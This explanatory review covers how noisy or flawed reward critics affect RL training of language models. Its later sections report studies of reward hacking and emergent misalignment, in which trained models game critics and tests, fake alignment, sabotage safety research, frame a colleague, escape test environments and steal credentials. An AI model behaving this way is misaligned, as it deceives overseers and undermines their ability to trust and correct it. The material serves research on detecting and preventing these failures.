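When a critic's verdicts set the reward and its mistakes are random, training can in theory survive any number of mistakes, as long as the critic is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. Experimental results have varied. One model learned almost normally when the rewards for 40% of its questions were reversed, while another collapsed at 30%.

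### What random errors do to the reward

Suppose a critic with a 20% false-alarm rate and a 30% miss rate, and so a J of 0.5, gives accepted answers a reward of 1 and rejected ones 0. Right answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.3, whereas their true rewards are 1 and 0. Written generally:

expected reward = miss rate + J × true reward

GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward. If half the answers in a large group are right, the average is 0.55, so right answers score 0.25 above it on average and wrong ones 0.25 below. With a perfect critic, both distances would be 0.5. The miss rate adds the same amount to every answer's expected reward, so subtracting the average removes it and leaves the true signal multiplied by J.

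The usual version of GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

In a large group, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J ÷ σ, where σ is the standard deviation.

Rad and colleagues used this gap to calculate how training changes p, the model's probability of answering a given question wrongly:

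change in p per step = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

The learning rate, η, sets the size of each step. One factor of p(1 − p) appears because the model can learn from comparing the answers in a group only if some are right and some are wrong. The other appears because a given change in the model's internal scores changes a probability most when that probability is near one half.

All the other terms are positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. When J is positive, p shrinks towards 0 and the model learns. When J is 0, any change in p is due to chance. When J is negative, p grows towards 1, and more training makes the model worse.

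Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, and they estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. That is about right at the start, but their equation implies that the delay grows as training continues. For the critic above, reducing p from 50% to 10% takes about 2.3 times as long as with a perfect critic, and reducing it to 1% takes about 4.6 times as long. With a perfect critic, σ shrinks as errors become rare, and dividing by it strengthens the signal from the few that remain. False alarms prevent this by keeping σ large.

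### A test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. The model wrote eight programs for each problem, and the researchers randomly reversed the verdicts of the unit tests at fixed rates. Before training, it solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems. After two passes through the training data, the averages over five runs were:

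| J | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicted, but the collapse at −0.1 was much faster than the equation predicts. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer programs, which the system cut off and scored as 0, lowering J further during training. The experiment also can't confirm that every positive J leads to the same final accuracy, because the noisier runs were still well behind when training ended.

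At the same J of 0.3, misses did more damage than false alarms. Rad and colleagues link this to their result that errors die out faster in the long run if the critic raises no false alarms, but by that result the critic that only missed errors should have done better, not worse. A better explanation is that most of the model's answers were wrong. With 13 right answers out of 100, a critic that misses 70% of wrong answers accepts the 13 right ones and 61 wrong ones. A critic that raises false alarms on 70% of right answers accepts about four answers, all of them right.

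At 13% accuracy, the equation also predicts that learning is about 2.3 times as fast with the false alarms as with the misses. With groups of eight, the ratio falls to about 1.25, because nearly three quarters of the groups contain no accepted answer when false alarms are this common. Above 50% accuracy, the equation predicts that false alarms slow learning more than misses do. The finding that misses are worse may therefore apply mainly to questions that the model usually gets wrong.

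### Why the experiments disagree

The most encouraging result comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of the questions. With 40% reversed, J is only 0.2, but accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were reversed. Training failed at 50%, where J is 0.

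However, much of that improvement did not require accurate rewards. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "First I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the model began to reason for so long that it ran out of space before answering. Checking answers therefore added 5.6 points to the peak. The run with 40% of rewards reversed kept 95% of the total improvement, but that figure overstates how robust training was, because the run kept about a third of the 5.6 points that came from checking answers.

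El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, reversed the rewards of individual answers and found much larger losses. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation. These are the final accuracies:

| Model and test | Perfect critic | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 | J = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% | 48.4% |
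| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% | not tested |

At a J of 0.3, Qwen3-4B lost 27 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing. Lv and colleagues report the opposite, that Qwen models tolerated noise well and Llama-3.1-8B did not. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4. Ranking model families by noise tolerance can't explain both results. A small loss can also mean that training added little even with a perfect critic, so there was little gain to lose.

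#### Whole questions or single answers

Lv and colleagues reversed the grades for all answers to a question because they expected that errors on single answers would only slow learning. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Plesner and colleagues in which errors on single answers did more harm than errors on whole groups of answers. Reversing the grades for up to 15% of groups kept the best result within 2 points of the noise-free run, while reversing them for 10% of individual answers lowered results by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

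A likely reason is that many groups contain only right answers or only wrong ones. Reversing every verdict in such a group leaves all its rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from it, but a single error makes the rewards unequal. If eight answers are all right and the critic rejects one, the rejected answer gets an advantage of −2.6 and the other seven get +0.4. GRPO therefore pushes the model hard away from a right answer. Such pushes cancel out over many random errors, but they make each update less reliable.

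#### Limited training and the pull of the original model

The claim that noise affects only speed assumes unlimited training. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed time, and any delay that remains at the end counts as lost accuracy. They also used a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour. They proved that, with a fixed penalty, random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles, so training for longer can't recover all of the loss. For ordinary GRPO, the settling point satisfies:

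final odds of a right answer = original odds × exp(J ÷ (β × σ))

Here β is the strength of the penalty. The proof does not establish that the loss is large. With the critic from the worked example and a starting accuracy of 50%, accuracy settles at about 74% if β is 1, but above 99.9% if β is 0.1. With a perfect critic, accuracy approaches 100% in both cases. The loss is therefore very small in this idealised model when the penalty is weak, and the heavy losses in the experiment probably have other causes as well.

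Ratio clipping is a standard safeguard that limits how much a single update can change the probability of what the model wrote. Its absence may have lowered the accuracy of noisy training in Gupta and Joshi's experiments, since they report that restoring it in a short test raised accuracy by about 6 points. El Mansouri and colleagues found that clipping stabilised training but did not replace the need to correct for the critic's errors.

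#### Weak models and bad luck

The equation for p describes the average effect of many updates, but a real model learns from a few answers at a time. As J falls, the useful signal shrinks while the random variation does not. Halving a small J roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to measure the signal with the same relative precision. If a model rarely produces correct answers, a run of bad updates could make them so rare that the model stops sampling them and can no longer recover.

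This may be how Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a positive J, though nobody seems to have tested this directly. Lv and colleagues attribute the model's poor tolerance to weak reasoning ability, which fits this explanation because a weaker model starts with fewer right answers to reinforce.

### Why random rewards improved some Qwen models

If J is 0, rewards contain no information about which answers are right. Yet Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from *Spurious Rewards* in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

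Researchers have proposed three explanations. The first is that clipping favours what the model already tends to write. Suppose clipping stops an update once a word's probability has risen by 20%. A word with a probability of 0.02 can then rise only to 0.024, while one with a probability of 0.9 can rise all the way to 1, because its limit would be 1.08. Even random rewards could then strengthen the model's habits. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in a style that resembles computer code, which happens to work well on mathematics problems.

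Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training with random rewards might help the model retrieve answers it had memorised. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, it stayed near its original level or made small, unstable gains, which the paper attributes to learning the answer format.

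The remaining explanation is that strong models can benefit from almost any training that makes them use abilities they already have. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found gains from random rewards outside the Qwen family and calculated that the clipping effect is too small to carry a useful signal. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) supports a version of this view, finding that random rewards improved both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on some logic tasks that suited them but did not help Llama on mathematics. The paper concludes that a model's fit with the task matters more than contamination alone.

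The evidence for contamination casts doubt on the size of the MATH-500 gain, but memorised mathematics problems can't explain Llama's improvement on logic tasks. Both explanations could be true, since a model could have useful habits as well as memorised answers. Random rewards also don't reliably help Qwen models. Qwen2.5-7B failed to learn when Lv and colleagues reversed half its rewards, and Qwen2.5-3B gained only 0.6 points at a J of 0 in the programming test.

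*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answer keys with the wrong answer that the model gave most often. Qwen models still improved on new problems when nearly all the keys were wrong, whereas Llama models earned high rewards in training but did poorly on new problems. These errors are not random, because a model can learn to give the rewarded wrong answer. Some of the supposedly wrong keys may also be right. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of the keys built this way in another study were correct.

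An improvement under noisy rewards is therefore weak evidence that a model learned from the critic. A run with random rewards would make a better baseline than the untrained model. Against that baseline, correct rewards added 7.7 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points against the untrained model.

### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know how often a critic errs, they can adjust its rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, studied two ways of doing this. The backward correction reverses the formula for the expected reward:

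corrected reward = (reward − miss rate) ÷ J

For the critic with a 20% false-alarm rate and a 30% miss rate, an accepted answer now earns (1 − 0.3) ÷ 0.5, or 1.4, and a rejected one earns −0.6. The critic accepts 80% of right answers, so right answers average 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1. Wrong answers average 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, so both averages equal the true rewards.

The correction is right only on average, and it gets noisier as J shrinks. With a 40% false-alarm rate and a 50% miss rate, J is 0.1, and the corrected rewards are 5 and −5. Right answers still get an average reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, but every individual reward is off by at least 4. Dividing by J multiplies the variance by 1 ÷ J², which is 4 when J is 0.5 and 100 when J is 0.1. A small mistake in the estimated error rates also causes a larger error in the corrected rewards when J is small.

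The forward correction avoids the division. It weights accepted answers by the false-alarm rate and rejected answers by the false-alarm rate minus one.

| Method | Accepted | Rejected | Average for right answers | Average for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected reward | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Backward correction | 1.4 | −0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward correction | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.5 |

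These weights make right answers average exactly zero. This depends only on the false-alarm rate, since a critic can't miss an error in a right answer. Wrong answers average −J, so training pushes against them whenever J is positive. As long as it is, the miss rate changes only how hard training pushes, so developers don't need to know it.

The forward weights are the original rewards minus 0.8. Subtracting a constant does not change the average direction of learning, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge, so their correction must help in some other way. It may help because it uses no group average. If a critic rejects every answer in a group, the model learns nothing under ordinary GRPO, while the forward correction trains it against all of them.

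#### How standardisation cancels a correction

Developers can easily apply the backward correction in a way that has no effect, by correcting the rewards before normalizing them within a group. Suppose the rewards in a group are 1, 0, 1 and 0. Their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. The corrected rewards are 1.4, −0.6, 1.4 and −0.6, with an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1, so the advantages don't change.

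This happens because the correction only shifts and stretches the rewards, and standardisation removes both changes. Cai and colleagues therefore divide by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the current group's standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without the critic's errors.

In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group average removes the shift but not the scaling, so the correction multiplies the signal by 1 ÷ J. This restores the signal's strength relative to the KL penalty. Weakening the penalty by the same factor should have much the same effect.

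#### Estimating the rates and testing the corrections

To estimate the false-alarm rate during training, Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck a random sample of rejected answers. Suppose an answer checker accepts 40 answers and rejects 60. The language model rechecks six of the rejected answers and finds that one is right, which suggests about ten false alarms among all 60. If every accepted answer is right, the checker has rejected 10 of 50 right answers, a false-alarm rate of 20%. The estimate depends on the language model's accuracy and on the assumption that the checker rarely accepts wrong answers.

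Across four models, training with this estimate and the forward correction raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests by 1.4 to 2.4 points compared with training on the uncorrected checker. Using the second opinions directly as rewards, without the correction, lowered the average for three of the four models. The corrections also helped in another test where errors were not strictly random, with a false-alarm rate of 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Uncorrected training lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%.

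El Mansouri and colleagues found that correction improved accuracy in all 22 of their comparisons with Dr. GRPO. The individual gains are less certain, because runs can differ by chance. Their tests of ordinary GRPO give some idea of how much. With one critic, the naive correction scored 3.7 points lower than no correction. By their own algebra, standardisation should cancel the naive correction and make the two methods equivalent, so most of the difference probably comes from chance or details of the implementation. El Mansouri and colleagues instead interpret the drop as evidence that both parts of their correction are necessary. The full correction gained 2.2 to 2.8 points in the same tests, which is less than the 3.7-point drop.

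Determining whether J is positive or negative takes a moderate number of trusted labels. El Mansouri and colleagues used 747 correct solutions and 747 deliberately corrupted ones, and their conservative formula puts the estimate of J within about 0.11 of its true value with 95% confidence. That margin is small enough to confirm that a J of 0.5 is positive, but it can't guarantee the same for a J of 0.1.

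The resulting J values did not predict which critic would train better models. AceMath-7B-RM had a higher J (0.59) than a critic based on Llama-3.1-8B (0.46). Yet without correction, Llama-3.2-1B reached only 52.5% on GSM8K when trained with AceMath's rewards, compared with 64.0% when trained with the Llama critic's. Qwen3-0.6B also did slightly worse with AceMath. One likely reason is that the models' own mistakes differ from the corrupted solutions used to measure J. AceMath may also consistently reject certain kinds of correct answers, which a single false-alarm rate would not reveal.

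## When do repeated errors in criticism teach the wrong behaviour?

A critic with a blind spot can have an excellent J before training and be useless by the end of it. Suppose a critic judges every answer correctly, except that it also accepts any answer containing a certain word. At first the model uses this word in 5% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. The critic then misses 5% of wrong answers and raises no false alarms, so J is 0.95. But an answer with the word always earns the full reward, so training can make the word more common. Once every answer contains it, the critic misses every error and J is 0. For this critic:

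miss rate = share of wrong answers that contain the word

If the critic instead missed 5% of wrong answers at random, J would stay at 0.95.

### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add three to six decimal numbers. At each of 500 training steps, the model being trained wrote four solutions to each of 64 new sums. A deliberately faulty critic set the reward, but the researchers could still track true accuracy because a program can check such sums exactly.

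They distinguish four outcomes. Training is ideal if the critic's error rates stay close to zero, and delayed if accuracy lags behind the ideal run but ends near it. It reaches a plateau if accuracy rises and then stalls at a lower level. It collapses if accuracy eventually falls. The table gives accuracy on 500 new sums after training. Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2%.

| Planted error | Outcome | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
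|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ideal | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | Delayed | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | Delayed | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a formatting mark | Delayed | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | Plateau | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau | 64.3% | 54.3% |
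| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The plateaus are worse than they look. Sampling from the untrained Qwen model less randomly was enough to raise its accuracy to 53.3%.

The two keywords had different effects because each led models to solve problems in a different way. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly reasoned correctly. Once nearly every solution contained it, all four solutions to a sum received the same reward, so learning stopped. Models rewarded for "python" began writing code. Asked for 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, one wrote a short program and then made up its output, giving −33.054 instead of 79.637.

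For the same sum, a critic that tolerates errors of 10% accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. With such critics, the miss rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range, so that the critic tolerated only overestimates or only underestimates. This critic made fewer errors at first, but the models trained with it ended up worse, especially OLMo3-7B. They suggest that a one-sided range keeps pushing the model's answers in one direction.

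### Why some triggers ruin a model

To predict which triggers do the most harm, Egashira and colleagues measured how often a trigger appears before training and how good the answers containing it are. They call the second quantity conditional advantage:

conditional advantage = average true advantage of the answers that contain the trigger

The true advantage is the one a perfect critic would assign. If two of four solutions are right, a phrase that appears only in the two right solutions has a conditional advantage of +1. A phrase that appears only in the two wrong solutions has −1, and a phrase that appears in one right and one wrong solution has 0.

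The researchers then trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, each time with a critic that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
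| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases correlated with good answers spread through the model's solutions and led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first. Those correlated with bad answers caused collapse if they were common, and tended to die out if they were rare. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions over and over, because the phrase came from them.

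The role of frequency makes sense if right answers and the bad habit compete during training. A right answer and a wrong answer containing the phrase get the same reward, so training strengthens both. OLMo3-7B starts with about 16% right answers, so a bad habit found in 13% of its answers competes much more strongly than one found in 6%. Rewarding the bad habit less often should also weaken it, and it did. When the critic accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models stopped exploiting the word.

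This is only a tendency. Each phrase had a single training run, 18 of the runs stopped early, and single words followed the pattern less consistently than phrases. Complete collapse also occurred with a critic whose miss rate was very low at the start. The result also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the critic that had ruined the other two models did not harm it.

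The model must also be able to learn to produce the trigger. When the critic accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range, the models had trouble producing answers in that range. In most runs, the miss rate stayed below 30% and the critic's errors only delayed training.

### Why systematic false alarms mostly cause delay

When a critic raises a false alarm, it withholds reward from a right answer but doesn't reward a wrong one. The model can still earn the reward by giving a right answer that avoids whatever the critic wrongly rejects. In the most extreme test, the critic rejected every answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic as usual. OLMo3-7B instead got around the critic by adding repetitive English words that confused the language-detection program.

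False alarms can teach odd habits even when accuracy recovers. They do lasting harm to accuracy if the model cannot avoid them. For example, a critic that rejects everything in some subject gives the model no signal there, however long training lasts.

### Code tests that let wrong programs through

Each planted error had one feature that earned the reward on every question. Errors in real tests are more scattered and may be harder to learn. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied MBPP, a widely used set of short Python tasks. Each task has only about three tests, so many wrong programs pass them all. Another project has written about 105 more tests per task.

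Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 of these tasks, using the original tests for the reward in one version and the larger set in the other. Each version had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the main questions and the analysis. The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the larger set. On 292 other tasks, scored with the larger set, the models trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower than those trained on the larger set, and Zhang could rule out a gap of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

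This is only partly reassuring, because training raised accuracy on the unseen MBPP tasks by less than three points in either version. Bad tests therefore had little gain to reduce, and a loss of 0.75 points would still be about a quarter of it.

Changes during training provide better evidence. On tasks with known gaps in their tests, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed a larger set of tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. These programs did not become more common during training, as they should have if the model were learning to exploit the gaps. Two other small models also showed no increase over 800 steps, although for one of them the experiment would probably have missed a rise of four points. The models already made the same mistakes before training. Zhang concludes that the tests failed to remove existing errors but did not teach new ones.

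One likely reason is that each gap belongs to a single task, so no single habit earns reward on every task. Correct programs also earned the same reward as wrong ones that were accepted, so the reward did not favour the wrong ones. However, in about one in eight groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the larger set.

The larger set of tests was sometimes wrong too. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed it and found that only about 48% were really wrong. Most of the others had run into a faulty test, an invalid input or a time limit.

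### Answer keys that repeat the model's mistakes

A wrong answer key does more harm than a missing test, because it rejects the right answer and rewards a wrong one. Suppose half the keys are wrong, and 30% of the model's wrong answers to those questions match the wrong key. On these questions the critic rejects every right answer and accepts 30% of the wrong ones, so its J is 1 − 1 − 0.3 = −0.3. On the rest its J is 1. If both halves have the same mix of right and wrong answers, the overall J is 0.35, which suggests slow but steady learning even though the reward favours wrong answers on half the questions.

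Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested keys of this kind. They took an earlier collection of supposedly wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, removed the 16.4% that were right, and trained the same model on the rest.

Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answer keys rose. It was 1.5 points lower than with correct keys when 10% were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all were wrong. With every key wrong, the model still did better on single attempts than before training, but no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before training.

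The model also earned about two and a half times as much reward from the wrong keys as from the correct ones. The wrong keys were answers it already tended to give, so it could earn rewards without finding anything new, and its answers became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. Wrong keys must also do damage in some other way, because keys chosen at random did even more harm, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its accuracy before training, depending on the test.

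People make systematic errors in answer keys too. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset in which a model turns plain English into database queries, and found that 372 of the keys were wrong. They corrected these by hand and trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on each version. The models trained on the original keys were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate. This is stronger evidence than the mathematics experiment because the errors occurred naturally and the models were much larger. However, few datasets probably have wrong keys for 62% of their questions.

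### Rubric critics that grow more wrong

With code tests, the share of false rewards stayed flat. It can rise when a language model decides whether an answer meets the criteria in a rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either a weak critic (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, three leading models judged the same answers. The researchers looked only at criteria for which the answer had just gained credit, weighted by their points:

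wrong share of new credits = new credits that all three models reject ÷ all new credits

With the weak critic, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of all science criteria, so its ordinary error rate gave little indication of this rise. With the stronger critic, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

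Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test, confirmed that quality suffered with the weak critic. The model's score peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas with the stronger critic it rose to the end. The critics made nearly the same kinds of mistake throughout training. They gave credit for criteria that an answer partly met, claims it only implied, and material that was on topic but didn't make the required point. The model received more of this undeserved credit as training went on. Mahmoud and colleagues had only one run per setting, but two larger models showed the same rise with the weak medical critic.

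The rubric's flaws remained even with a better critic. Three leading models judged answers to medical questions. With the rubric, they preferred the model trained with the stronger critic on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric points rewarded an answer for including something. After training, the answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise.

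In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a rubric critic to see when models discover them. Gupta and Joshi report that models began exploiting six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. They also describe several experiments in which models trained against a language model judge found outputs that the judge approved regardless of the question, and largely stopped answering.

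### Do rewarded errors spread beyond the task?

A model is reward hacking when it earns its reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of by doing the task. A model rewarded for cheating on a test might learn only to cheat on that test, or it might also become more willing to misbehave elsewhere.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned reward hacking on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and fake agreement with the aims of their training. This spread from a narrow lesson is called emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) says that the most reliable remedy in that study was to tell the model during training that hacking was acceptable in that setting. The model still hacked, but it did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

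Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems whose incorrect tests could be passed only by cheating, and hinted at the tricks available. Only the runs that learned to cheat misbehaved more in unrelated scenarios, such as one where the model could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. As before, giving the model permission to cheat prevented this wider misbehaviour, although they mention another replication that found no measurable benefit. They also prepared a model beforehand with about 56,000 documents that described cheating as acceptable. It endorsed this view when asked, but after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than a model without the documents.

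The permission experiment suggests that the spread depends on how the model interprets its behaviour, since both versions cheated and were rewarded for it. Zhang makes a related point about the leaky code tests, where the wrong programs were honest attempts that didn't look like cheating. An ordinary mistaken critique therefore probably carries less of this risk than a test the model knowingly games, but nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

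The misbehaviour can also be narrower than "misalignment" implies. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that o3-mini became more deceptive about its tools and more likely to sabotage oversight as it learned to hack. GPT-4o, trained on examples of hacking, scored 0% on the main test of general misalignment. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 training environments they knew were hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It never made such attacks before this training. Yet it seemed well behaved when no grader was evident, and the researchers found no sign of self-preservation or sabotage of research.

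The pursuit of high scores by any means spread in that experiment, and this behaviour is hard to detect with tests that offer no score. Anthropic has acknowledged a similar problem with its released models, whose pre-release audits gave no warning of the severe misbehaviour that later appeared in cybersecurity incidents.

Training a model in good conduct first does not reliably prevent it from learning to hack. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught gpt-oss-20b a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation, then rewarded it for hacking coding tasks. On one set of impossible tasks, the hacking rate of a model not taught the rules rose from 3% to 38%. Models taught the rules also learned to hack, and monitors caught a smaller share of their hacks. They still hacked less on short written tasks unlike those in training.

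Bad habits learned from examples can also persist. Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that when about 1% of the solutions a model imitated contained hacking, the habit could resurface during later reinforcement learning and spread to other kinds of task. Gupta and Joshi add that this happened in two of the six models, and that removing the hacked solutions beforehand prevented it.

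### Which remedies work on which errors?

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence during training against missed errors that a model can learn to exploit. Each covered a single task or a few models, and no remedy has worked on every kind of error.

For planted triggers, Egashira and colleagues tried replacing the faulty critic with a perfect one at regular intervals. Doing this at one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required it at every second step. The models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. The faulty critic then accepted every answer, so the models learned only from the steps with the perfect critic. This method is useful only where an external check exists but is impractical to run at every step.

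When answer keys are wrong, the keys themselves need correcting. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true error rates, but it still failed to make up for the wrong keys. The correction assumes that every question has the same error rates, which is false when some keys are right and others wrong. With half the keys wrong, none of the five alternatives beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on every test.

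Finding gaps in code tests takes little compute. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed a larger set of tests. These counts predicted well where false rewards would appear (a rank correlation of 0.80). Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of the false rewards, but would probably add little accuracy with models this small.

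When a model is trained with rubrics, the critic's errors and flaws in the criteria need different remedies. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a stronger critic makes fewer errors, but it costs more to run. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model can't keep tailoring its answers to the same criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flawed criteria before training starts.

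Developers can also stop training before the damage grows. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two likelihoods move closer together as the model learns the rubric's requirements. With the weak critic, they stopped converging within 100 steps of the point where the three leading models' scores peaked, while the reward kept rising almost to the end. This check needs no second critic, but it can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

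Gupta and Joshi also describe trying to repair a judge by training it on outputs it had wrongly accepted. The training prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge, but a new search still found outputs that the repaired judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

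## What happens when a model is its own only critic in training?

The wrong answer keys in Zhu and Kang's experiment were the model's own earlier mistakes. A model that trains without an answer key, external check or outside critic has to write its own key, usually a new one at every step.

### Rewards from votes and from confidence

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the answer key with a vote among the model's own answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and its most common answer becomes the label. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, so called because the model trains on the same questions it will later be tested on, without seeing the correct answers.

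This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. On another set of competition problems, a smaller model scored more than 20 points higher after training than it had by voting beforehand, so it did more than learn to copy its original votes. The Qwen2.5-Math results are hard to interpret because these models also improve with random rewards and may have memorised some test problems. But Llama-3.1-8B improved too, from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. The gains were smaller on harder questions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 45 points at the easiest of five difficulty levels and 17 at the hardest.

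Other methods don't use a vote and instead reward the model for being confident. One reward is the probability the model assigned to its whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. Another is the average logarithm of those token probabilities. A third, called self-certainty, measures how far the model's predictions for each next token are from giving every token the same probability.

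### How a wrong label can give right rewards

Suppose a model answers a question ten times. Two answers are correct, three share the same error, and the other five are all different and wrong. The shared error wins the vote, so the label is wrong. The three answers with that error wrongly get a reward of 1, and the two correct answers wrongly get 0. The other five correctly get 0, so half of the rewards are right.

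This protection depends on the errors being scattered, and training on the label makes them less scattered. The table shows how the answers to the same question converge.

| Shared error | Correct | Stray errors | Rewards that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 of 10 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 10 |
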